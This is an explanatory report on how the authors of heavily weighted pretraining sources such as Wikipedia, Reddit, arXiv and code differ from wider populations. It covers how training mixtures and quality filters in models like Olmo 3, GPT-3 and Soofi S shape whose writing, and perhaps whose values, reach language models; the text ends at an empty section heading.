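# Whose values are overrepresented among the authors of heavily weighted pretraining sources

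## From authors to stated values: the steps and the terms

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. A few sources have often counted for more in training than their size would suggest: Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, Stack Overflow (where programmers answer one another's questions), the scientific preprint server arXiv, and open-source code. The people who write for these sources differ from the world's population in gender, country and education, and also in politics where researchers have measured it. Whether their values show up in the opinions a chatbot states depends on several steps, and researchers have measured some of these steps much better than others.

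In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the US Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, about what he regards as left-wing bias on the site. According to *Cruz presses Wikipedia on bias amid growing conservative criticism*, he argued that Wikipedia's influence now reaches further because every major language model has trained on it. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* announces an inquiry into organised attempts to slant articles and also mentions chatbots' growing reliance on the site. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied the text that developers remove from training data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, they found that common filters disproportionately flag sentences mentioning transgender people, women and Central Americans. Cruz thinks one set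 of writers has too much influence and the researchers fear that other groups are vanishing from the record, but both assume that what goes into training shows up in what the model writes.

### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes tokens as short chunks such as common words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Nobody tells the model at this stage which opinions to prefer. But Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a forum thread well, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and writing style. Pretraining may end with midtraining, a short stage that uses selected and often machine-written text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost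 any document but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

In post-training, developers give the model example answers and collect judgements about which of its own answers are better, then train it further to make the preferred kind more likely. The finished assistant's stated values are the opinions and priorities it expresses when asked, so its reply to a question about immigration or children's duties to their parents is evidence of them. The term doesn't cover how the assistant acts when it carries out a task.

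Five steps connect the writers to the values a model states: who contributes to a source, what their text expresses, how much of it developers select and repeat, what the model learns from it, and what post-training changes. A finding about one step is weak evidence about the next unless the two are in fact linked.

### Who contributes

If the people who write the heavily used sources were much like everybody else, giving them extra weight would only repeat common views, and the chain would end here. It is hard to find out who they are because most people who use a site never write for it. An old rule of thumb about internet communities is that one user in a hundred creates new material. A survey of a site's users is therefore mostly a survey of its readers, and even among the writers, a few may produce most of the text. A group's headcount share is its share of the people who contribute,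 while its contribution share is its share of the text.

Suppose a home repair website has 1,000 contributors. Two hundred of them have a university degree and wrote 30,000 tokens each, and the other 800 wrote 5,000 each. The graduates' headcount share is 20 percent, but their contribution share is 60 percent because they wrote 6 million of the site's 10 million tokens. Models learn from tokens, so the contribution share is the relevant figure for training. A survey that counts each contributor once gives the headcount share.

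Whether graduates are overrepresented on the site depends on the comparison population, which must be named. Overrepresentation is a group's share among the authors divided by its share of that population, so a value above 1 means the group is overrepresented and a value below 1 means it is underrepresented. The site and the populations in this table are invented.

| Comparison population | Graduates' share of it | Overrepresentation by headcount | Overrepresentation by contribution |
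|---|---|---|---|
| The world's adults | 10% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Internet users | 20% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| One country's adults | 40% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The model's users | 75% | 0.27 | 0.8 |

The same 200 people have six times their proportional share in one cell and about a quarter of it in another. Both figures are correct because the rows use different comparison populations. The world's adults are the natural comparison for a claim about human values in general. Comparing with internet users helps separate the effect of who is online from the effect of who chooses to write. Arguments about left and right usually make sense only within one country, and a company may care most about the people who use its product. A ratio can mislead if it is reported without naming the population. Tests of finished models raise a similar problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate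 such models, warns that many claims of representativeness rest on demographically narrow evaluations.

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the history of the word "representative" and concluded that it can rarely be used without qualification. No sample can match its population on every trait, so anyone who calls a source unrepresentative has already decided which traits matter. Resembling the population is also not always the right aim. In one of their cases, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer farmers in the nineteenth century to estimate the harvest in their districts, and valued them because they were better judges of a crop than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms. Each farmer then served as an example of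 farmers in general, so being exceptional became a defect. Wikipedia's editors fill both roles. Being unusual may make them better reporters of what chemists or historians have established, but it makes them a worse sample of what people care about.

### What their text expresses

People's values may leave little trace in what they write. If so, we can learn little about the values in a model's training text from knowing who wrote it. Psychologists have tested this by comparing people's writing with their questionnaire answers, often using Shalom Schwartz's four broad families of values: openness to change, conservation (tradition, conformity, security), self-enhancement (power, achievement) and self-transcendence (the welfare of others). Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, had 230 Chinese speakers write about their guiding principles and the activities they wished to pursue,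 then counted words associated with each family. The counts correlated with the same people's questionnaire answers at 0.19 for self-transcendence, 0.17 for openness to change, 0.15 for self-enhancement and −0.01 for conservation. Even for self-transcendence, the word counts accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in the answers.

Other kinds of writing have done little better. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) reports average correlations of 0.07 and 0.12 for short life stories and 0.01 for stories that people made up in response to ambiguous material. It also cites earlier correlations of 0.10 to 0.16 for Facebook updates and 0.12 to 0.31 for essays in which people set out to describe their values.

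Some of this weakness arises because counting words from a list is crude and the texts were short. The correlations also describe individuals, whereas random noise averages out over many thousands of writers, so a group that cares more about tradition could still produce text with measurably more tradition in it. Averaging does not remove the effect of genre, which pushes every writer in the same direction. The life stories that Fischer and colleagues collected emphasized achievement more than the self-reports did. The researchers suggest this is probably because memorable episodes tend to involve showing that one has succeeded.

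How much a pretraining source reveals about its authors' values depends heavily on its genre. Wikipedia requires its editors to describe disputes without joining them, and to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, so an article about abortion should show little of what its editors think of it. Their values can still influence decisions that the rule leaves to judgement, such as which publications count as reliable and which events deserve an article. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia* criticizes such decisions, including the editors' rejection of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as a source, and an attempt to remove an article about a killing. Computer code reveals hardly anything about its author's views on religion or the family. People express views openly in forum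 arguments, but they also use irony, quote others and play devil's advocate, so some of the opinions they post are not their own.

Readers also disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 people to rate 5,211 posts from the social network X against Schwartz's values, and agreement between raters was low. For a post about how not every disability is visible, all the raters saw strong concern for other people and none saw tradition, but they split over humility. Agreement between an off-the-shelf language model and the raters was even lower. Earlier researchers trained classifiers to detect values on the assumption that each text has one correct label, and ran one of them on 11.4 million Reddit comments. Value profiles of whole sites built with such classifiers depend on the same assumption.

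### What developers select and repeat

Developers decide how much of each source a model is trained on. The training mixture lists the sources and each one's mixture share, which is its percentage of all the training tokens. Upweighting a source means giving it a larger share of the mixture than it has of the available text. Developers can do this by repeating the source, and they measure the repetition in epochs, the number of tokens drawn from a source divided by the number it contains. A developer who draws 30 million tokens from the 10 million on the home repair site trains the model on the site for three epochs. Multiplying a group's contribution share in each source by that source's mixture share, then adding the results, gives an estimate of how much of the whole training text the group wrote.

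Selection also happens page by page. A quality classifier is a small model that scores web pages by how closely they resemble chosen examples, and developers keep or repeat the pages that score high. Other filters remove text that contains words from a blocklist. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten quality and language filters to websites and recorded whose pages remained, using the descriptions that site owners give of themselves on their "about" pages.

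Stranisci and colleagues examined sentences that mention people and that at least one of four filters had flagged. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8 percent of the flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people (whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth). A list of slurs caught a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. A person can write about a group without belonging to it, so the audit cannot establish which authors' writing is removed disproportionately. But it gives a reason to doubt that the text reaching a model has the same slant as the text people wrote.

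The chain breaks at this step if a source with unusual authors gets very little weight, or if filters remove the parts that show their values. Synthetic rewriting, in which a model turns existing text such as a Reddit thread into new training text, complicates this step. The subject still comes from the people in the thread, but the wording comes from the model, and their opinions may or may not be kept.

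### What the model takes up

It is tempting to picture a base model as the average of everyone it has read. Marks and colleagues describe something closer to an author with a large cast of characters. On their account the model learns to simulate many different people, real and fictional, and the text so far determines which of them it continues. An idealised version fits in one line:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(type of writer | prompt) × P(answer | type of writer)

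The sum runs over all the types of writer the model can simulate. Suppose that on the home repair site, 70 percent of what graduates write about building rules favours stricter ones, compared with 40 percent of what the others write. With no clue about who is writing, a perfect predictor of the site's text would produce text favouring stricter rules 58 percent of the time (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40). If every contributor had written the same amount, the figure would be 46 percent (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40). But if the prompt makes clear that the writer has no degree, the figure is 40 percent, regardless of how much of the site graduates wrote.

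So the authors' shares should matter most when a prompt gives few clues about who is answering, as with a bare survey question. They would matter much less if the wording of the question, or the fact that an AI assistant is answering, already determined which character the model continues. A model might also learn facts and style from a source but very little of its authors' outlook. Testing these possibilities takes experiments that change the training text and check whether the model changes, since knowing the mixture is not enough.

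### What post-training changes

Post-training brings in the values of other people, who rate answers or write the rules. In the process Anthropic described in 2024, reviewers judged responses on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and training also used written principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If this stage overwrote the opinions the base model tended to express, the people who wrote the pretraining text would have little effect on the assistant's stated values.

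Marks and colleagues think post-training does something less drastic, picking out and refining one character, the Assistant, from material the model acquired in pretraining. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog offers some support. The company trained models on machine-written documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text, including stories in which AIs behave admirably. The models behaved better afterwards, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred behaviour. This is decent evidence that text like that used in pretraining can have a lasting influence on how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence about Reddit or Wikipedia, because Anthropic chose these documents for their effect and tested conduct rather than stated values.

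Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. A shorter version, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, and whether longer and more intensive post-training will make them less like simulated people. The more post-training does either, the less the people who wrote the pretraining text should matter.

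Post-training could also make an assistant resemble those authors. If the people who rate its answers share the education and politics of Wikipedia's editors, the assistant may sound like the editors even if it learned none of their values in pretraining.

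## How much weight each source gets in training mixtures

Epochs measure how often a model reads a source, but a source also gains influence when developers leave out a large part of everything else. To compare sources we therefore need a relative weight as well, which is a source's share of the mixture divided by its share of the pool (all the text the developers had prepared and could have used). Upweighted sources have a relative weight above 1. A short formula connects the two measures:

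relative weight = epochs of the source ÷ epochs of the pool as a whole

If training goes through one source twice but the pool as a whole four times, the source's relative weight is 0.5. Even though it is repeated, the source makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the pool.

### Olmo 3 as a worked example

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the complete training data of its Olmo models, so anyone can calculate both measures. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and a mixture of 5.93 trillion. The last two columns below are calculated from its counts.

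| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Mixture share | Epochs | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 | 3.7 |
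| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 | 1.1 |

Olmo 3's developers trained it on Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks for less than one full pass on average, and more than a third of the two sites' pages contributed no tokens. The sites still got slightly more than their proportional share, because training covered the pool as a whole only 0.64 times. The developers increased the share of code, mathematics and scientific papers much more.

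Filtering had removed most of the archived web pages before anyone set these weights. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion pages, and removing spam, very short pages and everything not in English left 38.8 billion, most of which were duplicates. The table therefore excludes anyone who writes only in Hindi, and changing the relative weights can't add their writing back. The Wikipedia row counts only the dedicated copy, but Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied the web pages, can contain further copies of the same articles.

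### Earlier mixtures

Wikipedia's reputation as a heavily weighted source comes from older models. OpenAI reported in its 2020 GPT-3 paper that it deliberately sampled some datasets more often because it considered them better. Wikipedia made up 0.6 percent of the available tokens (3 billion of roughly 500 billion) but 3 percent of the training mixture, a relative weight of about 5.

The same paper reports that 22 percent of the mixture came from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Other people wrote most of those pages, so Reddit users influenced GPT-3 more by choosing text than by writing it. The Pile, a public dataset that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, included a similar collection along with arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange (the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow).

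| Source | GPT-3 (2020) | The Pile (2020) | LLaMA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3%, 3.4 epochs | 1.5%, 3 epochs | 4.5%, 2.45 epochs |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 22%, 2.9 epochs | 10.0%, 2 epochs | no separate entry |
| arXiv | no separate entry | 9.0%, 2 epochs | 2.5%, 1.06 epochs |
| Stack Exchange | no separate entry | 5.1%, 2 epochs | 2.0%, 1.03 epochs |
| GitHub | no separate entry | 7.6%, 1 epoch | 4.5%, 0.64 epochs |

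LLaMA's training covered its whole pool about 1.1 times, so Wikipedia's relative weight was roughly 2.2 and GitHub's about 0.6. Olmo 3 gave code more relative weight than Wikipedia, at 4.7 versus 1.1. Two developers with different pools are thin evidence for an industry-wide trend, but arguments about Wikipedia's weight that rely on GPT-3 or LLaMA are based on a practice that Olmo 3 doesn't follow.

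### Mixtures from 2025 and 2026

Few recent models come with a complete account of their data, but Soofi S, a German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium, does. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source with its token count and planned epochs, and compares the mixture with the shares Nvidia published for its Nemotron 3 Nano model. The table also includes two smaller projects. For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose every step outsiders can check. For *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) built research models to study why assistants give such similar answers. A dash means that the developers list no separate entry for the source, though the web pages may include some of its text.

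| Mixture | Wikipedia | arXiv | Code | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 0.04% | 0.86% | 6.9% | – |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.0%, rewritten | – | 20.0%, half of it rewritten | 5.9%, rewritten |
| Soofi S, main phase | 0.2% (English) | – | 14.6% | – |
| Soofi S, later phase | 0.3% (English) | – | 16.4% | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, main phase | 0.6% | – | 15.3% | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, later phase | 1.3% | – | 14.0% | – |
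| Open-1B | – | about 4.2% | 12.0% | – |
| Springer and colleagues | 6.0% | – | – | 11.9% |

The size of the mixture explains much of the spread in the Wikipedia column. Springer and colleagues had 3.62 billion tokens of Wikipedia, almost the same amount as Ettinger and colleagues had in their pool. That was 6 percent of a 60-billion-token corpus, but one full copy would have made up only 0.06 percent of Olmo 3's mixture of nearly 6 trillion tokens. The web corpora that developers use have grown much faster than Wikipedia. Ettinger and colleagues would have had to include Wikipedia 48 times to give it the 3 percent share it had in GPT-3. They avoided repeating any kind of text more than about four to seven times, because further repetition quickly stops helping. Including Wikipedia seven times would have raised its share to 0.44 percent.

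Soofi S came closer to that limit. Its developers counted 10 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and planned five epochs in the main phase, which works out as a relative weight of about 3.5. They stopped after 20 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens they had prepared, so the real figure was nearer 4.3 epochs. The later phase added about two more. Soofi S therefore read English Wikipedia some six times, and it still made up about a quarter of one percent of the training text. (Token counts from different projects are only roughly comparable, since each splits and cleans text in its own way.)

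Wikipedia made up a larger share of the training mixture towards the end of training for both Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano. Droste and colleagues put their best material late in training on the theory that a model learns from it most effectively while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) is falling. If they are right, mixture shares averaged over a whole run understate the influence of sources that come late. Their evidence concerns skill at tasks, and nobody has shown that late text has extra influence on a model's opinions.

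A source can take up a large share of a training mixture without being upweighted, as Open-1B shows. Donaghy and colleagues gave each source a share in proportion to its size and made 0.89 passes over each, so every relative weight is exactly 1. Yet arXiv received about 4.2 percent of the mixture, an estimate based on the 8.0 percent they report for a bundle of scientific text that is a little over half arXiv. That is nearly five times arXiv's share of Olmo 3, where the developers had upweighted it almost fourfold. Open-1B's pool was much smaller, and Donaghy and colleagues had already favoured scientists when they chose what to put in it.

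Stack Exchange has no entry of its own in any of these recent mixtures, but its text may still be in them. The largest source of code in Soofi S is a collection of web pages that includes tutorials, blog posts and question-and-answer threads. It makes up 5.6 percent of the main phase and is used for three epochs, but the share that comes from Stack Overflow is unknown. Reddit is similarly hard to trace. A category called Crawl++ made up 2.9 percent of Nemotron 3 Nano's main phase. Nvidia's report on an earlier model family, Nemotron-H, described Crawl++ as including Reddit data but didn't give Reddit's share.

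Code makes up at least ten times as much of the large models' training mixtures as Wikipedia does, but it shows little of its authors' values, so the code column should count for less here. If these models pick up heavily weighted authors' values through pretraining, most of those values must come from prose, and the dedicated prose sources now have small shares.

### How developers choose the weights

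Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe the choice of a mixture as an optimisation problem. Let k be a list of shares, one for each source, that add up to 1. Then the best mixture is

k* = the k that minimises L(θ(k))

where θ(k) is the model that results from training on mixture k, and L is its error on some chosen test material. Solving this exactly would mean training a full-sized model for every candidate mixture, which nobody can afford, so developers use shortcuts.

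Setting source weights by a hand-written rule takes the least compute. Chen and colleagues note that developers often upweight sources with a reputation for quality, such as Wikipedia. Another rule, common in multilingual models, raises each source's share of the text to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives small sources more weight and large ones less. If one language has 99 percent of the text and another has 1 percent, the smaller one gets 3.9 percent of the mixture when T is 1.43 and 20 percent when T is 3.33. Well-known multilingual models have used both values of T.

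DoReMi, a method that Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the hand-set rule with a search. The researchers first train a small reference model on an ordinary mixture. They then train a second small model, and while it learns they keep shifting weight towards the sources on which it lags furthest behind the reference:

minimise over θ, maximise over k: Σ kᵢ × (error of θ on source i − error of the reference on source i)

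The search subtracts the reference model's error because some text is hard for any model to predict, and the search would otherwise give that text a lot of weight for no benefit. The large model's mixture is the average of the shares over this training run.

Xie and colleagues tried the method on The Pile, starting from shares they had recalculated after processing the text. Wikipedia's share fell from 9.2 to 7.0 percent, GitHub's from 4.3 to 1.8, Stack Exchange's from 9.3 to 1.5 and arXiv's from 10.5 to 0.4. The share of general web pages rose from 11 to 61 percent. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture averaged 6.5 percentage points higher on a set of benchmarks than one trained on the old mixture.

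To choose the mixture for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters and a different random mixture. They used about five models per category of text, so a search over 24 web topics would take about 120. They measured how well each model predicted the right answers to a suite of questions and exercises. For each task, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the result from the mixture, then looked for the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to the limit on repetition. When a new source arrived late, they took the mixture they had, kept its proportions fixed, treated it as a single source and searched again.

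The search for a mixture of web pages moved a lot of weight towards science, mathematics, technology and software development. Among programming languages, the search favoured Python over Java. In a test with larger models, performance held steady or improved on 41 of 54 tasks and got slightly worse on 13.

So one search nearly eliminated arXiv and the other raised its weight almost fourfold. The two searches used different pools of data and had different goals. DoReMi is designed to find a mixture that leaves no source badly predicted, whereas Ettinger and colleagues wanted high scores on tasks that include a lot of mathematics and code. When they tilted the test suite towards general questions, mathematics or programming, they got a different mixture each time. A source's weight in these mixtures depends heavily on what the developers chose to test.

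None of these methods has a term for who wrote the text. L could in principle measure how well a model predicts the writing of people from many countries or political camps, but the developers discussed here aim for low prediction error or high benchmark scores. The closest thing to a representation target concerns language. Droste and colleagues thought German was getting less attention than Germany's economic and scientific weight deserves, and raised its share to 7.2 percent of the main phase and 15.3 percent of the later one. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose first training stage used 82 percent of the available Korean web text and 40 percent of the English. Decisions like these change which countries the writers come from, but don't make those writers typical of their countries.

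Weighting sources to raise benchmark scores may also favour some authors as a side effect. If the tests resemble school and university examinations, text by highly educated people will probably raise scores most and so receive more weight. The pattern in Olmo 3 fits this, though its developers didn't record who wrote the pages they upweighted.

### Sources that return as rewritten text

Olmo 3's pretraining table has no row for Reddit, but 5.9 percent of the model's midtraining data was derived from it. Ettinger and colleagues chose Reddit communities with academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. Another 3.0 percent came from Wikipedia passages, for which a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote reading-comprehension questions and answers.

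The developers included the Reddit questions to improve test results. In a trial run of 10 billion tokens, replacing half of the web text with these questions raised the score on MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, by 3 points. The questions' 5.9 billion tokens are only about 0.1 percent of everything Olmo 3 was trained on before post-training, but more than twice the amount from Wikipedia during pretraining.

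Rewriting Reddit content as multiple-choice questions probably removes much of what would reveal the users' values. Each question needs a correct answer, so jokes, quarrels and personal judgements are unlikely to remain, and the political communities were never the target. The users still contribute the subject, and may also contribute an assumption about which answer is right. No one has measured how much of their outlook remains.

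Other developers then reuse the results. In the later phase of training Soofi S, Droste and colleagues included 25.8 billion tokens of question-and-answer text from the pool that Ettinger and colleagues released. The Reddit and Wikipedia questions in that pool add up to 25.8 billion tokens, so Droste and colleagues almost certainly used both sets in full, although the list of sources for Soofi S doesn't mention Reddit.

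Rewriting can also greatly increase the weight of a small part of a source. For SYNTH, a dataset by the French company Pleias and the AI Alliance, models produced 79.6 million pieces of text from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, whereas Olmo 3's Wikipedia pool has 6.7 million pages. SYNTH's texts total more than 41 billion words, or about 700,000 for each source article. Soofi S's main phase included 120 billion tokens from the English part of SYNTH, compared with 50 billion from English Wikipedia. Whoever selected SYNTH's source articles therefore influenced more of that mixture than all of English Wikipedia's editors did directly.

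Training mixtures also include machine-written material based on code. In Soofi S's main phase, original files from public repositories make up 4.0 percent of the mixture, and machine-written reviews, explanations, translations into other programming languages and other material based on such files make up 5.1 percent. Anyone estimating how much of the training text a group wrote has to decide whether to count this material, since including it can more than double the total for a source.

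### What closed laboratories disclose

The companies behind the best-known assistants publish no mixture tables. Droste and colleagues observe that most releases of open-weight models document the training data with little more than a total token count. SK Telecom discloses more than many, reporting its mixture by categories such as web text, code and books.

Licences give some indication of which sources companies want. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements with Reddit and Stack Overflow in 2024. In its IPO filing that year, Reddit valued the data licences it had signed in January at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. Companies may also have used a site's text without a licence. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had used Reddit's text for training without permission.

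Wikipedia is a special case because anyone may reuse its text under a free licence. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, charges only for delivering the text quickly and reliably. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. The same service supplied the copy of Wikipedia used to train Soofi S.

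A contract establishes a developer's access to a source, but not the number of epochs or the source's share of the mixture. Soofi S is a rare case where both the licence and the weight are public. Its developers paid for an archive of 916 German newspapers and trade journals. They planned two epochs of it for the main phase, where it made up 1.3 percent of the mixture, and left it out of the later phase.

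## How quality filters favour text that resembles these sources

Web pages made up about three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. A community can influence that portion without writing much of it if developers use its text as the standard for judging other pages. A hundred thousand Reddit answers would be a negligible share of a mixture of several trillion tokens, but developers can use them to help determine which of ten billion web pages a model is trained on, and how often.

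### How a quality classifier works

Developers start with positive examples, which are texts they want more of, and negative examples, which are usually a random sample of ordinary web pages. They then train a small model to tell the two sets apart. A simple version counts the words and pairs of words on a page and combines the counts into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ is how often the first word or word pair appears, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. Training raises the weights of expressions that are more common in the positive examples and lowers the others. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the page came from the positive set. The formula does not measure whether the page is true or useful.

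The simplest way to filter scored pages is to discard those below a cut-off score. GPT-3's developers instead selected pages at random, with odds that depended on the score, so some low-scoring pages stayed in.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used the scores to decide how often to repeat each page. They sorted 9.7 billion web pages into 24 topics, ranked the pages within each topic and divided each ranking into 20 equal tiers. Each topic then got its own repetition curve u(q), the number of times training includes a page at quality percentile q:

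tokens drawn from a topic = tokens available in it × ∫₀¹ u(q) dq, with u(q) never above 7

The search for a good mixture had already set how many tokens each topic should supply, so the curve only had to divide them between better and worse pages. In the developers' example, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. So although Olmo 3's web pages averaged 0.55 epochs, individual pages ranged from zero to as many as seven.

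Repeating the top-scoring pages gives the classifier much more influence than a cut-off does. Suppose a developer wants 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. A cut-off would take the top quarter once, and the top 5 percent of pages would supply a fifth of the result. Three copies of the top 5 percent and one copy of the next 10 percent also come to 250 billion tokens, but the top 5 percent then supply three fifths. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeating the best pages worked better than a cut-off when data was scarce.

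Ranking pages within topics also limits the classifier's influence. A recipe is ranked only against other pages on its topic, so a classifier that gives science pages high scores can't by itself shift the mixture from cooking to science. In Olmo 3, that kind of shift came from the mixture search.

### Whose text sets the standard

OpenAI built WebText, the dataset behind GPT-2 (2019), from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. It used no classifier, so a few votes from a mostly young and male group could admit a page. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined a public reconstruction of the dataset. One percent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75 percent of its documents, and the largest sources were British and American news organisations such as the BBC and the Guardian.

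For GPT-3, OpenAI used this collection to help filter the rest of the web. Its classifier's positive examples were Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit, so Reddit users' choices could affect whether the filter kept pages that none of them had seen. EleutherAI used only Reddit-linked pages as positive examples for The Pile, while for LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references.

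Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), ran 416 experiments on how to build a training set and chose a different standard for their quality classifier. Their positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes how the DCLM researchers paired ELI5 questions with the answers that had the most karma, or points from Reddit users' votes. About 200,000 positive examples and as many negative ones were enough to train the classifier. Reddit users therefore both wrote and selected some of the text that set the standard for quality.

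Other developers soon adopted this recipe. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for personal devices, lists OpenHermes and ELI5 among its positive examples. Ettinger and colleagues used both for Olmo 3 and added UltraChat and WildChat, two large collections of chatbot conversations. Chatbots therefore wrote much of the text that a page must now resemble to pass these filters.

Hugging Face filtered its widely used FineWeb-Edu dataset using a language model's ratings instead of a reference community. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes how Meta's Llama 3 70B rated 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to predict those ratings for all the other pages. A cut-off of 3 removed about 92 percent of the original dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a cut-off of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, about four times as much.

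Wikipedia's style still helps a page under this system. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by more than 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 percent of the pages went from failing a cut-off of 3 to passing it. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Some of the gain may have come from tidying messy pages, which any competent rewrite would do, but presentation clearly affected the score.

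The same researchers asked master's students to rate 100 pages by the criteria Llama had used, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The sample favoured pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Student newspapers and GPT-3's filter

Web pages rarely reveal much about who wrote them, so Gururangan and colleagues used US high-school newspapers, which they could match to a place, to study whose writing GPT-3's filter would keep. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools had published between 2010 and 2019. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books as positive examples and 240 million words of Common Crawl as negative examples. On new text, the rebuilt filter distinguished positive from negative examples 92 percent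 of the time.

The researchers averaged the scores for each school, then ran regressions on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The table shows their results converted to percentage points of the quality score. Asterisks mark estimates that were not statistically significant.

| Difference between schools | Main model | With vote share added |
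|---|---|---|
| County is 10 points more rural | −0.7 | −0.2* |
| 10 points more local adults have degrees | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Local home values are twice as high | +1.0 | +0.3* |
| School has twice as many students | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| School is public | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| County voted 10 points more Republican in 2016 | – | −1.1 |

Each effect is small, but they add up. For example, one school might be in a fully urban county, where 60 percent of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and another in a county that is 80 percent rural, where 20 percent have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. If the schools are otherwise alike, the main model predicts a score about 11 points higher for the first. But the model explains only 14 percent of the variation among schools, so most of the differences have other causes.

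The voting result is harder to interpret because Republican counties tend to be rural, and adding vote share to the model makes the estimates for rural location and home values smaller and no longer statistically significant. Gururangan and colleagues thought wealth and geography were more plausible explanations than parents' politics, and left vote share out of their main model. A county's vote is also poor evidence of what a 16-year-old reporter thinks. The result is consistent with the filter giving lower scores to writing from Republican areas, but it doesn't show that the filter detects conservative opinions.

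Subject and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Some of the gap between schools may therefore come from what their newspapers cover, since an article about a national election resembles the filter's positive examples much more closely than a profile of the graduating class does.

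### Website owners and their occupations

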